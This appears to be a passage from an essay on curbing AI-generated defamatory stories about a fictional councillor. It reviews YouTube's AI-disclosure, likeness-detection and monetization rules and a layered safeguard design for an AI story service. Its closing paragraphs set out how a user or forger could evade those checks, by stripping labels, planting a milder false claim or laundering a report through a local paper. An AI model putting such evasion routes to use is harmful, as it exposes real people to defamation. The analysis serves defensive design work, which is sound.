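YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. Two of the examples in its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* resemble the Ellison story: a video that shows a public figure stealing something they didn't steal, and one that makes it look as if a real person has been arrested. If a creator repeatedly fails to disclose, YouTube can label their videos, remove the videos, or suspend the creator from its revenue-sharing programme.

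The rule concerns realistic pictures and sound, so it covers much less of a narrated story. Creators don't have to disclose that they used AI to make a script, title or thumbnail. A person could read version A aloud over ordinary footage of the town hall and apparently wouldn't have to label the video.

Since May 2026, YouTube has placed its AI label directly below long videos and on top of short ones, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube also adds labels when its systems detect realistic AI content that the creator didn't disclose. Creators can remove most of these if they think the system made a mistake, but they can't remove labels from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or videos whose metadata marks them as fully AI-generated. A label alone doesn't affect how often YouTube recommends a video or whether it earns money.

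Likeness detection gives people some control over how their faces are used. YouTube asks them for government identification and a short video of their face, then searches each newly uploaded video once for possible matches. They can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove a video. In March 2026, YouTube opened the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and reporters (*Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) quotes YouTube executive Leslie Miller as saying that the risks of impersonation were "particularly high for those in the civic space".

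The tool became available to celebrities in April, including those without a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). After a further expansion, Android Authority reported that there were effectively no strict requirements for who counts as an eligible "creator". Ellison could therefore probably enrol, but she would have to give YouTube her identity documents and a scan of her face to guard against videos that may never exist.

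Even then, the tool would miss most versions of her story. It looks for faces, so it can't find a written post, a narrated video without her picture or a fake recording of her voice, though YouTube plans to add voice detection. Only adults can use it. It can also return genuine footage, which she would have to sort from the fakes.

Finding a video doesn't guarantee its removal. Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, reviewers consider factors including whether the video is realistic, carries a disclosure, is satire or shows a public figure committing a crime. Ellison would have a strong case for removing a realistic, unlabelled video of her taking money. The brass-band sketch would probably stay up, as it should. YouTube requires the complaint to come from Ellison or her lawyer, not from her colleagues on the council.

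YouTube can also stop paying for this material. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) describes July 2026 guidance that bars channels from earning money from templated storylines, realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing a celebrity has died, and AI characters that pose as human experts on politics. An earlier version of the policy already excluded channels that only read out other people's text, such as news feeds. Matt Halprin, the company's head of trust and safety, called the mass-produced videos "content farming", according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026).

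This policy fits the channels that reused a Michelle Obama plot for Jasmine Crockett, and taking away their income may discourage them more than deleting one video at a time. But much of the policy is about originality, so a carefully made, original story about Ellison's bribe could still qualify, while a dull but accurate series on council budgets might not. Reviewers can't watch every video, so they concentrate on things like a channel's main theme and its most viewed and newest uploads. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* points out that losing the income doesn't take a video offline. The policy also has no effect on a neighbour who posts version A out of spite.

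### Corrections that reach the copies

A correction on the original page doesn't change copies that people have already saved. The service can reduce this problem by letting users share a link instead of a file, so anyone who opens the link later sees the corrected version. It can also replace copies saved in its own app and tell users why.

If the arrest report turns out to be fake, the company can search its fact record for every story that relied on it, including stories Ellison has never seen. This works for all three kinds of falsehood, provided somebody notices the problem. A company that ignores a complaint may weaken its position in court.

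Deleting the story without explanation leaves readers believing what they remember. A correction should open with "Police did not arrest Mara Ellison", and it should go to the people who read the story. To reach them, the service has to keep a record of who read what, which is a real loss of privacy. The correction also puts her name and the word "arrest" on another page, which a poorly designed system might use as evidence that she was arrested.

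An AI service can do little about copies of its fiction on other platforms. Those platforms could search for matching files, as YouTube does for copyrighted material, but they would need the service's help. The search might still miss a screenshot with a new caption or a friend's summary of the story.

### The Ellison story with every safeguard in place

In version A, the checks on sources won't catch the bribe, because it came from the user. The rule for officials should stop the story, and the service might offer to replace the bribe with a feud about biscuits. If the service instead allows invented crimes that are labelled, the plot list marks the bribe as invented, the accusation check sends it to a reviewer, and the story appears as "The Envelope" with a notice in its first sentence.

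The user can then copy the story to Facebook and leave out that sentence. He could also have used an open model without these safeguards. If he only wants people in Pellbrook to distrust Ellison, he can ask for the scene with the drawer, which contains no accusation to flag. Some readers who see the label and believe it may still think less of Ellison.

Version B does best. The bribe isn't in the fact record or the plot list, so the software should remove it, and if it doesn't, the accusation check may catch it. Smaller errors are more likely to survive. If the model writes that Ellison refused to meet the auditors, the accusation check may pass it because refusing a meeting isn't a crime, which leaves only the comparison with the record to catch it. Neither check works if the trusted local newspaper has confused the two Ellisons, because the false conviction is then in the record.

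Version C depends on the first few steps. The list excludes the fake site, the rule on independent sources rejects a lone report of an arrest, and the delay gives Ellison two days to find out about the report. If all three fail, the accusation check can still flag the arrest, and a reviewer can phone the police. That call is probably the most reliable safeguard, but it is also among the most expensive, and the service would have to make it for many stories that turn out to be harmless.

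A patient forger could still get past these safeguards by persuading the real Pellbrook newspaper to repeat the report and waiting for the delay to end. The forger could also plant a milder claim, such as that Ellison had hired a criminal lawyer. That isn't an accusation, so it would avoid both the delay and the requirement for a second source. The model would then be asked to write a gripping scene based on an accurate audit and a false claim about a lawyer.
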